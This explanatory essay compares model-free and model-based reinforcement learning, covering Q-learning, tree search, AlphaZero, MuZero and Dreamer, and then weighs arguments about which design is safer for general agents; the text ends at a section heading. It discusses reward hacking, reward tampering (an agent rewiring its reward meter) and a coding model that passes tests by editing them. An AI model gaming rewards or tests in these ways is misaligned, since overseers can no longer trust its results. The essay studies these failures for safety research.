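# Model-free and model-based reinforcement learning and the safety of general agents

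## Two ways to turn reward into behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns how to act from a numerical signal called the reward. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play Go and Atari games, to control robot hands, and to improve the reasoning of language models.

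Reinforcement learning methods fall into two broad families. A model-free agent acts from a rule or a set of estimates stored during training. A model-based agent can also predict what its actions will lead to and use those predictions to compare its options before it acts. AI safety researchers have argued for each family as the safer foundation for general agents, meaning agents that can handle many kinds of task in many settings. Much of the disagreement is about what each design does when the reward is wrong or the surroundings change.

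### States, rewards and values

At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. In chess the state is the position on the board, an action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps its observations to actions. An observation can leave out part of the state. A household robot, for example, sees only one room at a time. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore lets the policy depend on the task and the whole history of observations and actions.

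A good policy brings in a lot of reward over time, and the usual measure of this is the expected discounted return. Starting from a state s, Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the first reward the agent receives, r₁ the second, and so on. E is the average over all chance outcomes when the agent follows its policy. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. V(s) is the value of state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. A value function is a learned estimate of either quantity.

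Besides expressing impatience, the discount factor γ affects whether the values can guide an agent to its goal. Murphy uses the example of a short line of cells in which only the last cell gives a reward, which is 1. With γ at 0, stepping towards the goal has value only from the cell next to it, so the agent has no guidance anywhere else. With γ at 1, every move from every cell is worth 1, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the values give it no direction. With γ at 0.9, stepping towards the goal is worth 1 from the nearest cell, 0.9 from the next and 0.81 from the one after, so the agent takes the shortest route.

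The last component is the world model, which predicts the next state from a given state and action. Zhu complains that people also apply the term to video generators and to systems that predict observations and actions together. In the narrow sense, a world model predicts only what happens next, so an agent that plans also needs an estimate of how much reward each outcome carries. That estimate can be wrong even when the world model is right.

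### Looking the answer up and working it out

A model-free agent learns a policy or value function from reward and uses it to act, without a world model built in by its designers. A model-based agent has an explicit world model and uses it to plan, to train a policy, or both. According to Janner (2020), in *Model-based reinforcement learning*, a model-based system can predict what will happen if it takes a given action, while a model-free system skips the modelling and directly learns how to act. Janner adds that the distinction blurs in practice and is best used as a rough guide.

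The formulas show how close the two are. Suppose an agent has the correct value Q(s, a) for every action under the best possible policy. Choosing well is then a matter of looking up the action with the highest number. Suppose instead that it has the correct state values V, a reward estimate R and a world model p, where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It can then calculate, for each action,

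R(s, a) + γ × the sum over every s′ of p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

and take the action with the highest result. These are two routes to one number. If all the ingredients are correct, the agent that looks up and the agent that calculates behave identically.

The online discussion *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* illustrates this with noughts and crosses. One player works out each move from the rules by searching through the possible continuations. Another looks up its move in a table that covers every position. An opponent could not tell from their moves which was which. If the rules change, the first player adjusts as soon as it has the new ones, while the second keeps playing the old game until someone rewrites the table.

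Model-free agents can pursue goals too. A commenter in the same discussion points to AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, model-free systems for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, which look fairly goal-directed, and suggests that there is a smooth spectrum between habit and goal-seeking. That seems right as a description of behaviour.

### When the agent pays for its optimisation

Another pair of terms sorts agents by when they do the heavy computation. Direct optimisation means searching for the best answer to each case as it arises. Amortised optimisation means doing the optimisation during training, so that a learned function can later give answers with little computation. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes how this helps when a system has to solve similar instances of the same problem repeatedly, since the learned function can use what the instances share to predict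 their solutions. Amos reports that this can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each instance afresh.

Amortisation, a term from accounting, here means spreading the computation used in training over many later decisions. Suppose a search takes one second per decision, while a policy takes a thousandth of a second but first needs 100,000 seconds of training. After about 100,100 decisions, the policy has saved as much time as its training took. The search may also be too slow for a robot that must act many times a second. However, a policy fits individual cases less closely. As Murphy notes, a search can tailor the action to the current state, whereas a stored policy relies on its training to generalise to that state.

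Treating "model-based" as a synonym for "direct", and "model-free" as a synonym for "amortised", is often harmless. But some model-based methods are amortised and some model-free methods are direct, and these exceptions matter for safety.

First, an agent can have a world model and never use it when choosing actions. PlaNet and Dreamer are related systems that learn from images to predict what will happen. PlaNet uses its predictor at every step to search over action sequences, whereas Dreamer uses its predictor beforehand to generate imaginary experience, trains a policy on that experience, and then acts from the policy. A recent version, DreamerV4, learned its world model from 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play. Its policy began as an imitation of the human players and then, according to Murphy, improved by training only on the model's predictions. Zhu describes optimisation in such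 systems as "amortized into the policy parameters". Janner traces the approach to Dyna, an earlier algorithm by Richard Sutton that alternates between learning a model, generating data from it and training a policy on the data.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the standard names for these two uses of a model, decision-time planning (PlaNet) and background planning (Dreamer). Below, "planner" means an agent, or part of one, that chooses actions at the time of acting by predicting and comparing their consequences. By this definition, PlaNet is a planner but Dreamer is not, even though it has a world model.

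A model-free policy can also learn to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts agents with no explicit world model among those that can plan at decision time. "Model-free" therefore describes what the designers built, not necessarily what the network learned in training. The terms fit language models even less well because, as Murphy remarks, their policy and world model are the same network.

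### Two rooms

A small example shows how the difference affects behaviour. An agent starts in a room with two doors. The left door leads to a room that gives a reward of 10, and the right door leads to one that gives a reward of 5. The agent returns to the start after each visit. Each trip gives only one reward, so discounting does not matter.

Two agents have practised here for a long time, and both go left every time. The planner has a world model (the left door leads to the left room, the right door to the right room) and an estimate of the reward in each room. The cached learner, a model-free agent, stores two numbers for the start room, 10 for "left" and 5 for "right".

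Now the reward in the left room drops to 0. Both agents learn this when an engineer places each of them directly in the room and they receive no reward. Neither has entered through the left door since the change.

The planner changes its estimate for the left room to 0. On its next trip it compares 0 with 5 and turns right. It can do this without ever having walked left and received no reward, because its world model connects the left door to the room and the room to its new reward.

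The cached learner goes left. Its stored 10 belongs to the action "left" in the start room, and nothing has happened to that action yet. Only a trip can change the number, by the rule

new value = old value + 0.1 × (pay received − old value)

where 0.1 is the learning rate. With a pay of 0, each trip leaves nine tenths of the old value, so after k trips the agent holds 10 × 0.9^k. The sequence runs 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56, 5.90, 5.31, 4.78. Only after the seventh trip does "left" fall below 5, and by then the agent has passed up 35 units of reward that the planner collected. A learning rate of 0.5 would cut the delay to two trips, at the cost of values that lurch about whenever the pay is noisy. If the engineers had switched off learning before deployment, the agent would go left for ever.

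Designs that combine the two methods behave in intermediate ways. A cached learner that also has a world model for background planning, as in Dyna, can rehearse seven imaginary trips overnight and turn right in the morning. If it has no time to rehearse, it goes left like any other cached learner.

Murphy describes another halfway design, the successor representation. It stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state after a given action, and multiplies these counts by the current reward estimates. For "left", the stored forecast is one visit to the left room and none to the right, so the value immediately becomes 1 × 0 + 0 × 5 = 0, without any search. The forecast holds only for a particular policy and layout. If a builder swapped the corridors instead of the rewards, the agent would have to relearn the expected visits.

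### Quick to correct, quick to mislead

If the designers cut the reward on purpose because they found that visits to the left room were doing damage, the planner would stop at the next decision, while the cached learner would do the damage seven more times. This faster response is the safety case for planning. More generally, Murphy points out that an agent with a world model can optimise any reward function its designers give it, including one whose constraints keep changing. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* likewise counts fast adaptation as a key advantage of decision-time planning, provided the model is accurate.

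But the planner cannot distinguish a correction from an error. If the left room is still worth 10 and the 0 comes from a broken meter, the planner abandons the better room at once. The cached learner keeps choosing the left room for seven trips, which may be long enough for somebody to notice the fault and repair it.

An error that makes a reward too high is more worrying. Suppose the left room still gives a reward of 10, but a typing mistake sets the reward in the right room to 100, when the designers think a visit there is worth 5. Both agents again learn of the change by being in the room. The planner turns right on its next trip and keeps doing so. The cached learner still has a stored value of 5 for "right", so it has no reason to go there except by chance. Many agents sometimes act at random in order to explore. Under one common scheme in Murphy's survey, the agent picks an action at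 random on one trip in ten, which with two doors means going right on 5% of trips. It therefore takes twenty trips on average to make its first visit.

That first visit raises the cached learner's stored value for "right" from 5 to 5 + 0.1 × 95 = 14.5, above the 10 for "left", so from then on it favours the wrong room too. Learning slowly delays the mistake for an uncertain time but gives no lasting protection, and the larger the error, the fewer visits it takes to change the agent's preference. A learner whose training has ended would avoid this particular mistake, but it would also miss every later correction.

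So the planner responds sooner to both corrected and mistaken rewards. Which matters more depends on how often the designers get the reward right, how quickly they spot an error, and how much harm an agent can do in the meantime. We can't settle that from the two-room example, which also leaves out everything a capable agent might do besides choosing a door.

### Three ways to go wrong

Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the reward as written but fails to do what the designers wanted. In an example from Murphy, a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball might learn to tap it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

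Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. For example, if the room with the most reward was always on the left during training, the agent might navigate skilfully to the leftmost room in a new building, whatever that room contains.

Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task. In the two-room building, the agent would rewire the meter that records its reward and leave both doors alone.

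A first guess from this example, which may not hold for stronger agents, is that planners should be more prone to hacking and tampering because they pursue whatever the current reward favours, and learned policies to misgeneralisation because they carry old training into new places. A weak agent with a badly written reward taps a football. In Nick Bostrom's well-known thought experiment, which Murphy retells, an optimal agent rewarded for making paper clips turns the whole world into a factory for them, because nobody wrote down the constraints. A strong enough learned policy might also plan internally, in which case knowing its design would tell us little about how it chooses. Which design makes each of the three failures more likely, and does the answer still hold when the agent is very capable?

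## How learned policies, planners and hybrids work, and how capable each has proved

The better an agent is at getting reward, the more harm it can do when the reward is wrong. A safety comparison therefore has to start with how learned policies and planners work and how capable each is. Some of the strongest game-playing programs combine the two by using a trained network to guide a search, then training the network on the search results.

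### Learning from reward alone

Q-learning is the classic model-free method. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. Whenever it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α (alpha) is the learning rate, and the maximum is taken over every action a′ available to the agent in s′. The bracket is the agent's error, which equals the reward it just received plus the discounted value of its best next action, minus the value it had expected. In the two-room building, each trip ended with its reward, so the next-action term was zero. In longer tasks, that term carries information about a reward back to the actions that led to it.

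Information about a reward spreads slowly through the estimates. Suppose a corridor takes four steps to cross and pays a reward of 1 at the far end, with γ at 0.9, α at 1 and every estimate starting at 0. The first crossing changes only the estimate for the last step, which becomes 1. The second crossing raises the estimate for the step before it to 0.9. The estimate for the first step stays at 0 until the fourth crossing, when it reaches 0.729. A planner with a correct map could work out all four numbers after finding the reward once.

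Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy gives each action a probability π(a | s), and after each action training shifts the network's weights in proportion to

(G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

G is the discounted return that followed the action. The baseline b is roughly the expected return from that state. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. The update therefore makes an action more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse.

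In the two-room building, suppose the reward is 10 in the left room and 5 in the right, the agent picks each door half the time, and the baseline is 7.5. Going left earns 2.5 more than the baseline, so the update makes that choice more likely, while going right earns 2.5 less, so the update makes that choice less likely. If a single adjustable number controls the choice and the learning rate is 0.1, either trip raises the probability of going left from 50% to about 53%.

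Many systems learn the baseline with a second network, called the critic, alongside the policy network, called the actor. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind, also limits how far one update can move the policy. Neither Q-learning nor PPO needs to predict the next state, because both learn from the states the agent actually reaches.

### Searching with a model

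Model-predictive control is the simplest planner in wide use. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) traces the idea to the 1960s and 1970s and its name to chemical process control. The agent observes its state and considers sequences of actions several steps long. For each sequence, it predicts the outcome with its world model, then sums the predicted rewards and a value estimate for the final state. It takes only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the new state.

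Replanning limits the effect of prediction errors because each new plan starts from the agent's actual state. The value estimate at the end of each plan accounts for the reward expected beyond the planning horizon. Without it, a robot that plans two seconds ahead would have no reason to start a one-minute walk to a charger.

In board games the number of sequences explodes. With 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 729 million ways to play the next six moves. Monte Carlo tree search deals with this by looking mostly where the prospects seem good. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe the version in MuZero, a DeepMind program. The search builds a tree of possible futures through many short simulations. Each simulation walks down the tree from the current position, and at every branching point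 it takes the action with the highest score on

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried action a in state s. P(s, a) is the probability that a trained policy network assigns to that action, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total for all actions in that state. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and grows very slowly. The formula favours actions that have led to good results, and actions that the network rates as probable but the search has hardly tried.

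Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%. After nine simulations the search has tried A eight times, with an average result of 0.5, and B once, with a result of 0.6. A's score is 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 3/9, or about 0.83. B's is 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 3/2, or about 0.98. The tenth simulation therefore tries B, although the network gave A the higher probability.

When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the network evaluates the new position and the search adds it to the tree. The search then uses the result to update the average value of each action on the path. After the last simulation, the agent chooses among its real actions in proportion to how often the search tried each one. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

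### Hybrids: AlphaZero, MuZero and Dreamer

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It was given the rules, so it had a perfect world model. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Tree search uses both outputs. After each game, training adjusts the network to predict how often the search tried each move and who actually won.

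In this way the network is trained on the results of the search. Suppose the network gives B a probability of 20%, but the search uses 600 of its 800 simulations on B, making the training target 75%. If the network learns this, the next search in a similar position starts from the improved estimate and can use its simulations on harder questions. In the terms of the previous section, AlphaZero performs direct optimisation at every move and amortises the results as it goes.

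A good network also lets the search be selective. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the original AlphaZero paper, reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional engine it played in 2017, searched 70 million. AlphaZero won the match (Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas, 2024, *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout*). The same design worked for chess, shogi and Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this surprising, since strong chess and shogi programs had relied on game-specific methods.

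It is hard to say how much of a program's strength comes from its network and how much from search. Bertsekas notes that AlphaZero's trained network could choose moves by itself, but it is too inaccurate for that, and the program plays much better with search. He reports a common belief that long lookahead contributes most. But Gundawar and colleagues mention a later chess program that reached grandmaster level without search, using a network of 270 million parameters, so a large enough policy can learn much of what search would otherwise have to find.

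MuZero removed the need for known rules. One part of its network turns observations into an internal state. Another predicts the reward and the next internal state from an internal state and a possible action. A third gives move probabilities and a value. The search uses only their predictions. Training compares these predictions with what happened over five real steps and with the results of earlier searches. The internal state need not resemble a board or a screen, as long as the predicted rewards, values and moves are right. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

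*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, which trains three networks at once. The world model compresses what the agent sees into a compact state and learns to predict the next state, the reward and whether the episode will continue. It must also reconstruct the original input from that state. The critic estimates returns, and the actor chooses actions.

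To train the actor, Dreamer starts from a remembered situation, and the actor and world model generate an imagined future of 16 steps. The critic estimates the return after those steps. A policy-gradient update on this imagined experience then makes actions more likely if they led to a higher return than the critic predicted. Dreamer therefore trains its actor with a model-free learning rule, applied to experience generated by a model.

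### One step of lookahead as a Newton step

How much can a search improve on the values it starts with? Bertsekas has a precise answer. The values of a perfect agent satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × the sum over s′ of p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

The expression in brackets is the planner's calculation from the previous section, so a state's value equals the value of its best action. Real problems are usually too big to solve exactly, so training produces approximate values. A planner that looks one step ahead puts these values into the right-hand side and takes the best action. Bertsekas shows that this amounts to one step of Newton's method for solving the equation.

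Newton's method solves a difficult equation by replacing its curve with the tangent at the current guess and solving for the tangent. In planning, each fixed policy has its own Bellman equation, which has no maximum and so is a straight line. The planner chooses the policy that looks best under the current guess, and that policy's line touches the curve of the full Bellman equation at that guess. Solving for the tangent therefore gives the true value of the planner's policy. Near the solution, the error after each step is roughly proportional to the square of the error before it, so the method converges very fast.

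A small example of the kind Bertsekas uses shows the effect. A machine's distance x from a target doubles at every step unless a push u corrects it, so the next distance is 2x + u. Each step has a cost of x² + u², and the best possible policy has a total cost of about 4.24x² from a starting distance x. The planner starts with a guess that the future cost from any distance x is Kx², and uses that guess to choose each push.

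| Guess K | Steps of lookahead | True total cost (times x²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | grows without limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.63 |
| 0 | 3 | 4.33 |

A guess of more than twice the correct value still gives a policy within about 5% of the best. A guess of 0.5 makes the planner push too weakly, and the machine becomes unstable, but one more step of lookahead prevents this. With three steps, the planner comes within 3% of the best policy from a guess of zero, which requires no training. Each extra step improves the guess before the Newton step. Bertsekas notes that if the numbers of states and actions are finite and γ is below 1, a long enough lookahead gives an optimal policy however bad the original guess was.

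Planning can change a trained policy's behaviour a lot, which matters for safety. The size of the single Newton step depends on how wrong the starting values were, so an agent with poor values may behave quite differently once it plans. An agent with nearly perfect values has little left to gain, but its behaviour could still change a lot, because two very different plans can have almost the same value. The result limits how much reward the planner misses, but not how far its actions differ from those of the trained policy.

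The planner must, however, compare all its options exactly at the first step. A tree search with few simulations doesn't do this, because it mostly tries what its network already recommends. Also, if the world model or the reward is wrong, a longer lookahead brings the planner closer to the policy that is best for that model and reward, not for the actual task.

Gundawar and colleagues tested the idea by adding one move of lookahead to existing chess engines. For each legal move, one engine predicts the opponent's reply and another evaluates the resulting position. Stockfish with this extra layer beat ordinary Stockfish by very large margins at fast time limits. The margins shrank at longer limits, where Stockfish already plays almost perfectly. The layered version also used much more computation. With 30 legal moves, it needs about 60 engine calls per move, although parallel hardware can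 cut the delay to about twice that of one call.

They also found that if the engine standing in for the opponent is too weak, it predicts poor replies, and the program may choose a catastrophic move because those replies don't exploit it. An inaccurate model of the opponent can therefore make a plan fail even when the evaluations are excellent.

### Data and final performance

One well-known comparison comes from MuZero's results on 57 Atari games, where model-free agents had been ahead. The scores below are medians over the games, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%.

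| Agent | Type | Frames of experience | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | model-free | 200 million | 192% |
| Rainbow | model-free | 200 million | 231% |
| LASER | model-free | 200 million | 431% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | search with a learned model | 200 million | 731% |
| R2D2 | model-free | 37.5 billion | 1,921% |
| MuZero | search with a learned model | 20 billion | 2,041% |

Planning helped MuZero most when data was limited. With 200 million frames, a variant called MuZero Reanalyze, which repeats its searches on old experience to get fresh training targets, scored 70% higher than the best model-free agent. With billions of frames, MuZero scored only 6% higher than the model-free agent R2D2, although it used about half as much experience.

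These agents differ in more than whether they plan, so Schrittwieser and colleagues also ran a more controlled test on the game Ms. Pac-Man. They kept MuZero's network size and amount of training but replaced its search-based training with Q-learning. The Q-learning version learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. They attribute this to search giving the network better targets to learn from. The test covered only one game, but it suggests that search is valuable during training as well as when choosing moves. The trained MuZero played Atari well even when it picked moves from its policy network alone.

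DreamerV3 provided evidence for world models on a much wider set of tasks. Hafner and colleagues ran it on more than 150 tasks in eight domains with the same settings throughout, and it beat PPO in all eight. On a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, it did better after 100 million frames than two model-free agents, IMPALA and R2D2+, did after a billion. The designers of those two agents were not trying to reduce the amount of data needed, so the tenfold gap somewhat overstates Dreamer's advantage. On ProcGen, a set of games with randomised levels, DreamerV3 only matched the best specialised model-free method.

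DreamerV3's best-known result came from Minecraft, where a player has to collect twelve items in sequence to reach a diamond. It was the first program to find diamonds without human examples or a training curriculum. Every agent the team trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, using one graphics processor for nine days. An earlier OpenAI system called VPT imitated human players and then used reinforcement learning, with 720 processors for nine days.

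The newest world-model agents need less interaction with the environment, or none. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded play. It outperformed VPT's offline agent using a hundredth of the data, and practising inside the world model gave better results than imitation alone. Training the two-billion-parameter model took a lot of computing power, using between 256 and 1,024 of Google's specialised chips.

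Other work has improved DreamerV3 on simulated control tasks, with uneven gains. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) counts the steps needed to reach 85% of DreamerV3's best return. On a task that involves making a simulated cheetah run, DreamerV3 needs about 698,000 steps and the best version of Mind Dreamer about 246,000. On a harder task, turning an object with a robot finger, DreamerV3 needs 580,000 and Mind Dreamer does slightly worse. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) raises DreamerV3's average score on a two-link pendulum task from 150 to 237 out of 1,000. A world model is little help in finding a reward that the agent has never come across, and when the same task gives reward only rarely, the score rises from 8 to 35, which is still close to failure.

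Model-free algorithms have also become more general. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) presents MR.Q, which uses the same settings on several standard benchmarks. It performs competitively with both specialised and general methods, and it runs much faster and uses fewer parameters than general model-based agents. MR.Q learns its internal representation partly by predicting what happens next, as a model-based agent would, but it never plans with those predictions or trains on imagined experience. So some of the benefit people credit to world models may come from learning to predict, even without planning.

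### New rewards and wrong models

A planner can respond to a new reward immediately, as in the two-room building, but many model-based agents would adapt less well. MuZero's internal state keeps only what helps to predict the rewards, values and moves of its original task. If the designers rewarded something else, such as avoiding a colour on the screen, the model might have no information about colour, and its value estimates would still be based on the old reward.

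Dreamer's world model should transfer better to a new task because it learns to reconstruct everything the agent observes. When Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals, they found that Dreamer's performance depended mostly on this reconstruction and much less on predicting reward. But Dreamer acts from a stored policy, so its behaviour would not change until that policy had been trained on the new task with experience simulated by the world model.

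World models can also share knowledge between tasks. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a line of work in which one model trained on many tasks together does better than separate models for each. According to Bertsekas, if an engineer keeps updating the model as a machine wears or its load changes, lookahead still works as a Newton step towards the solution of the new problem.

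The main drawback of learned models is that their errors grow with the length of a prediction. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and errors never cancel, it will get a whole 15-step sequence right about 74% of the time, and a 100-step sequence about 13% of the time. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), which uses DreamerV3 to let robots adapt after a change, limits its imagined futures to 15 steps partly for this reason.

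MuZero showed the same limit in Atari games, where its improvement levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, though longer searches did little harm. In Go, its play kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than in training. Search presumably helped less in Atari because the learned model was less accurate there.

A planner also tends to choose plans whose value it has overestimated. Suppose 100 plans are all worth exactly 0, and the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 2.5, and the agent will choose it. Engineers can reduce this problem by using several value networks instead of relying on any single one. When *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added model-predictive control to MR.Q, it also increased the number of value networks from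 two to ten and made the training weight on predicting what happens next twenty times as large.

### Where language-model agents fit

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Zhu points out that this can teach several skills at once. Predicting the next words resembles learning a policy when the text describes a situation and then what somebody did, and learning a world model when it describes an action and then its results. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples and train it with reinforcement learning.

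That last stage is largely model-free. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a task and an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a computer program, sets the reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this approach for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. During training, the model generates a group of answers to the same question, and those that score above the group's average are made more likely. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. This is the policy gradient again, with the group's average as the baseline and no critic, separate world model or tree search.

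The resulting model usually writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) says that this often helps with arithmetic and logic because it breaks a problem into smaller parts, but that the written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Some of this reasoning may be a learned form of planning.

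DeepSeek also tried tree search, and its paper on R1 reports that the attempt failed. The team split answers into smaller steps, searched over them with the help of a value network, and trained both the language model and the value network on the results, much as AlphaZero does. It blamed two problems. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, and capping their number made the search manageable but could trap it in mediocre answers. The value network, which guides every step of the search, was also hard to train for half-finished reasoning. The team accepted that search can improve a model's answers when a good value network already exists, but it could not reproduce AlphaZero's cycle of repeated improvement.

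Search has worked better where a computer can check the results exactly. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model with an AlphaZero-style search for proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean checks whether each step is valid and shows what remains to be proved, which gives AlphaProof an exact world model that ordinary text lacks. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method. DeepSeek's failure with search therefore seems to reflect the difficulty of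 open-ended text and weak value estimates rather than a problem with search itself.

### Two forecasts

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published *Welcome to the Era of Experience* in April 2025. They argue that human data is running out as a source of progress in areas such as mathematics and coding, and predict that future agents will learn mostly from their own interactions with the world. Those agents would act over months or years and take their rewards from measurable results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks, instead of from a person's opinion of each answer. Silver and Sutton also expect agents to plan with world models that predict the consequences of their actions, so their essay is not a defense of model-free learning in particular.

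Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, separates learned policies from planners in *World Models*, his slides for an April 2026 lecture (LeCun, 2026). He counts language-model agents among the learned policies and says they have "no way to imagine the effect of actions". He advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control, except to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan's outcome differs from the agent's prediction. His company, AMI Labs, builds planners of this kind, which he presents as both safer and more capable.

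As of late 2026, language-model agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. This progress in text and code is hard to reconcile with LeCun's suggestion that such systems cannot solve new problems by searching for a solution. It fits Silver and Sutton's view better, because an agent can attempt programs and formal proofs millions of times and have each attempt reliably checked. But these agents still depend on human data, since their training starts with an enormous amount of human writing.

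LeCun's case is stronger for the physical world. In his slides, he accepts that AI can write code and win mathematics competitions, but asks why it still cannot clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a teenager can. He proposes that AI learn from video first. V-JEPA 2, one of the models he presents, trained on a million hours of video before researchers used a version of it for robot planning. A robot cannot learn to stack plates through a million attempts that break them, so it has much more to gain from predicting what will happen before it moves.

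## The argument that learned policies are safer than planners

LeCun presents planners as the safer and more capable design. Beren Millidge disagrees about safety in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), an essay written at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Safety researchers had often imagined a future general AI as a planner of unlimited power, while nearly all the systems engineers were building were learned policies. Millidge thinks the two would be dangerous in different ways, and that learned policies are likely to be much safer.

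### Millidge's argument

A planner works out a new answer to each situation, so its behaviour depends on how far it can search. With more computation, it may find an option it has never taken and nobody expected. Millidge argues that, given enough computation, a planner's behaviour can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before. Engineers would then learn little about how a planner behaves on a fast computer by testing it on a slow one.

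A learned policy does not search for solutions, so its behaviour in a new situation depends on how its network generalises from the training data. Millidge doubts that neural networks can generalise very far. With unlimited computation, a planner could find the best solution to a problem, whereas a learned policy could form the best possible estimate, from its data, of what solutions look like. For example, if somebody asked a language model for a textbook from 2100 on how to align AI, a better model would only imitate more faithfully what people today might guess the book contains, because no such book is in the training text.

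If dangerous behaviour is improbable given the data, extra computation should make a learned policy safer by making it fit the data more closely. The main remaining risk is misgeneralisation, where the network gives a dangerous action more probability than the data warrants. Millidge also expects learned policies to be easier to forecast, because prediction errors tend to fall along smooth curves, known as scaling laws, as developers add data and computation. These curves show sharply diminishing returns. If the error were proportional to computation to the power −0.05, for example, ten times as much computation would cut it by only 11%. Sudden jumps in ability would therefore be less likely.

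Finally, the choice of data gives engineers a second safety tool. Millidge says the reward function is the only thing they can control in an unlimited planner, so it has to be right. With a learned policy, they also choose the examples, and might be able to instil a "general fuzzy notion of 'human values'" without writing those values down as a formula.

Millidge didn't claim to know which kind of agent would come first, but guessed that it would be a hybrid that relies mostly on learned responses, just as people handle familiar tasks by habit and plan only when a task is new and they have the energy.

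### Does staying close to the data keep an agent safe?

An agent can stay close to its past behaviour and still do the wrong thing, as the cached learner in the two-room building did when it kept walking to a room that no longer gave a reward. A commenter under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), an essay that draws on Millidge's ideas, recalls a real case. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level, so the policy learned to go right rather than to collect the coin.

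The same experiment supports Millidge's point about data. According to the commenter, moving the coin to random places in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix the problem. But somebody first had to notice that the coin's position was the flaw. A similar flaw may be harder to notice in an agent that runs a company's accounts than in a game with one coin.

Engineers also have less control over the data in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training on examples. The agent produces its own experience, and the reward determines which behavior training reinforces. Millidge accepts that obtaining good solutions to learn from is the hard part, and that reinforcement learning has to rely on proxies. Suppose a language model learning to code passes the tests by editing them. If the reward counts this as success, cheating becomes part of the data, and a policy that stays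 close to its data will cheat.

The claim about forecasting has a similar weakness. Scaling laws predict average error over an enormous number of cases, and a rare behaviour hardly affects the average. If one version of a policy did something dangerous once in a million decisions and the next did it once in 100,000, the average error would barely change, but an agent that makes a million decisions a day would go from one dangerous act a day to ten.

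### "Reward is not the optimization target"

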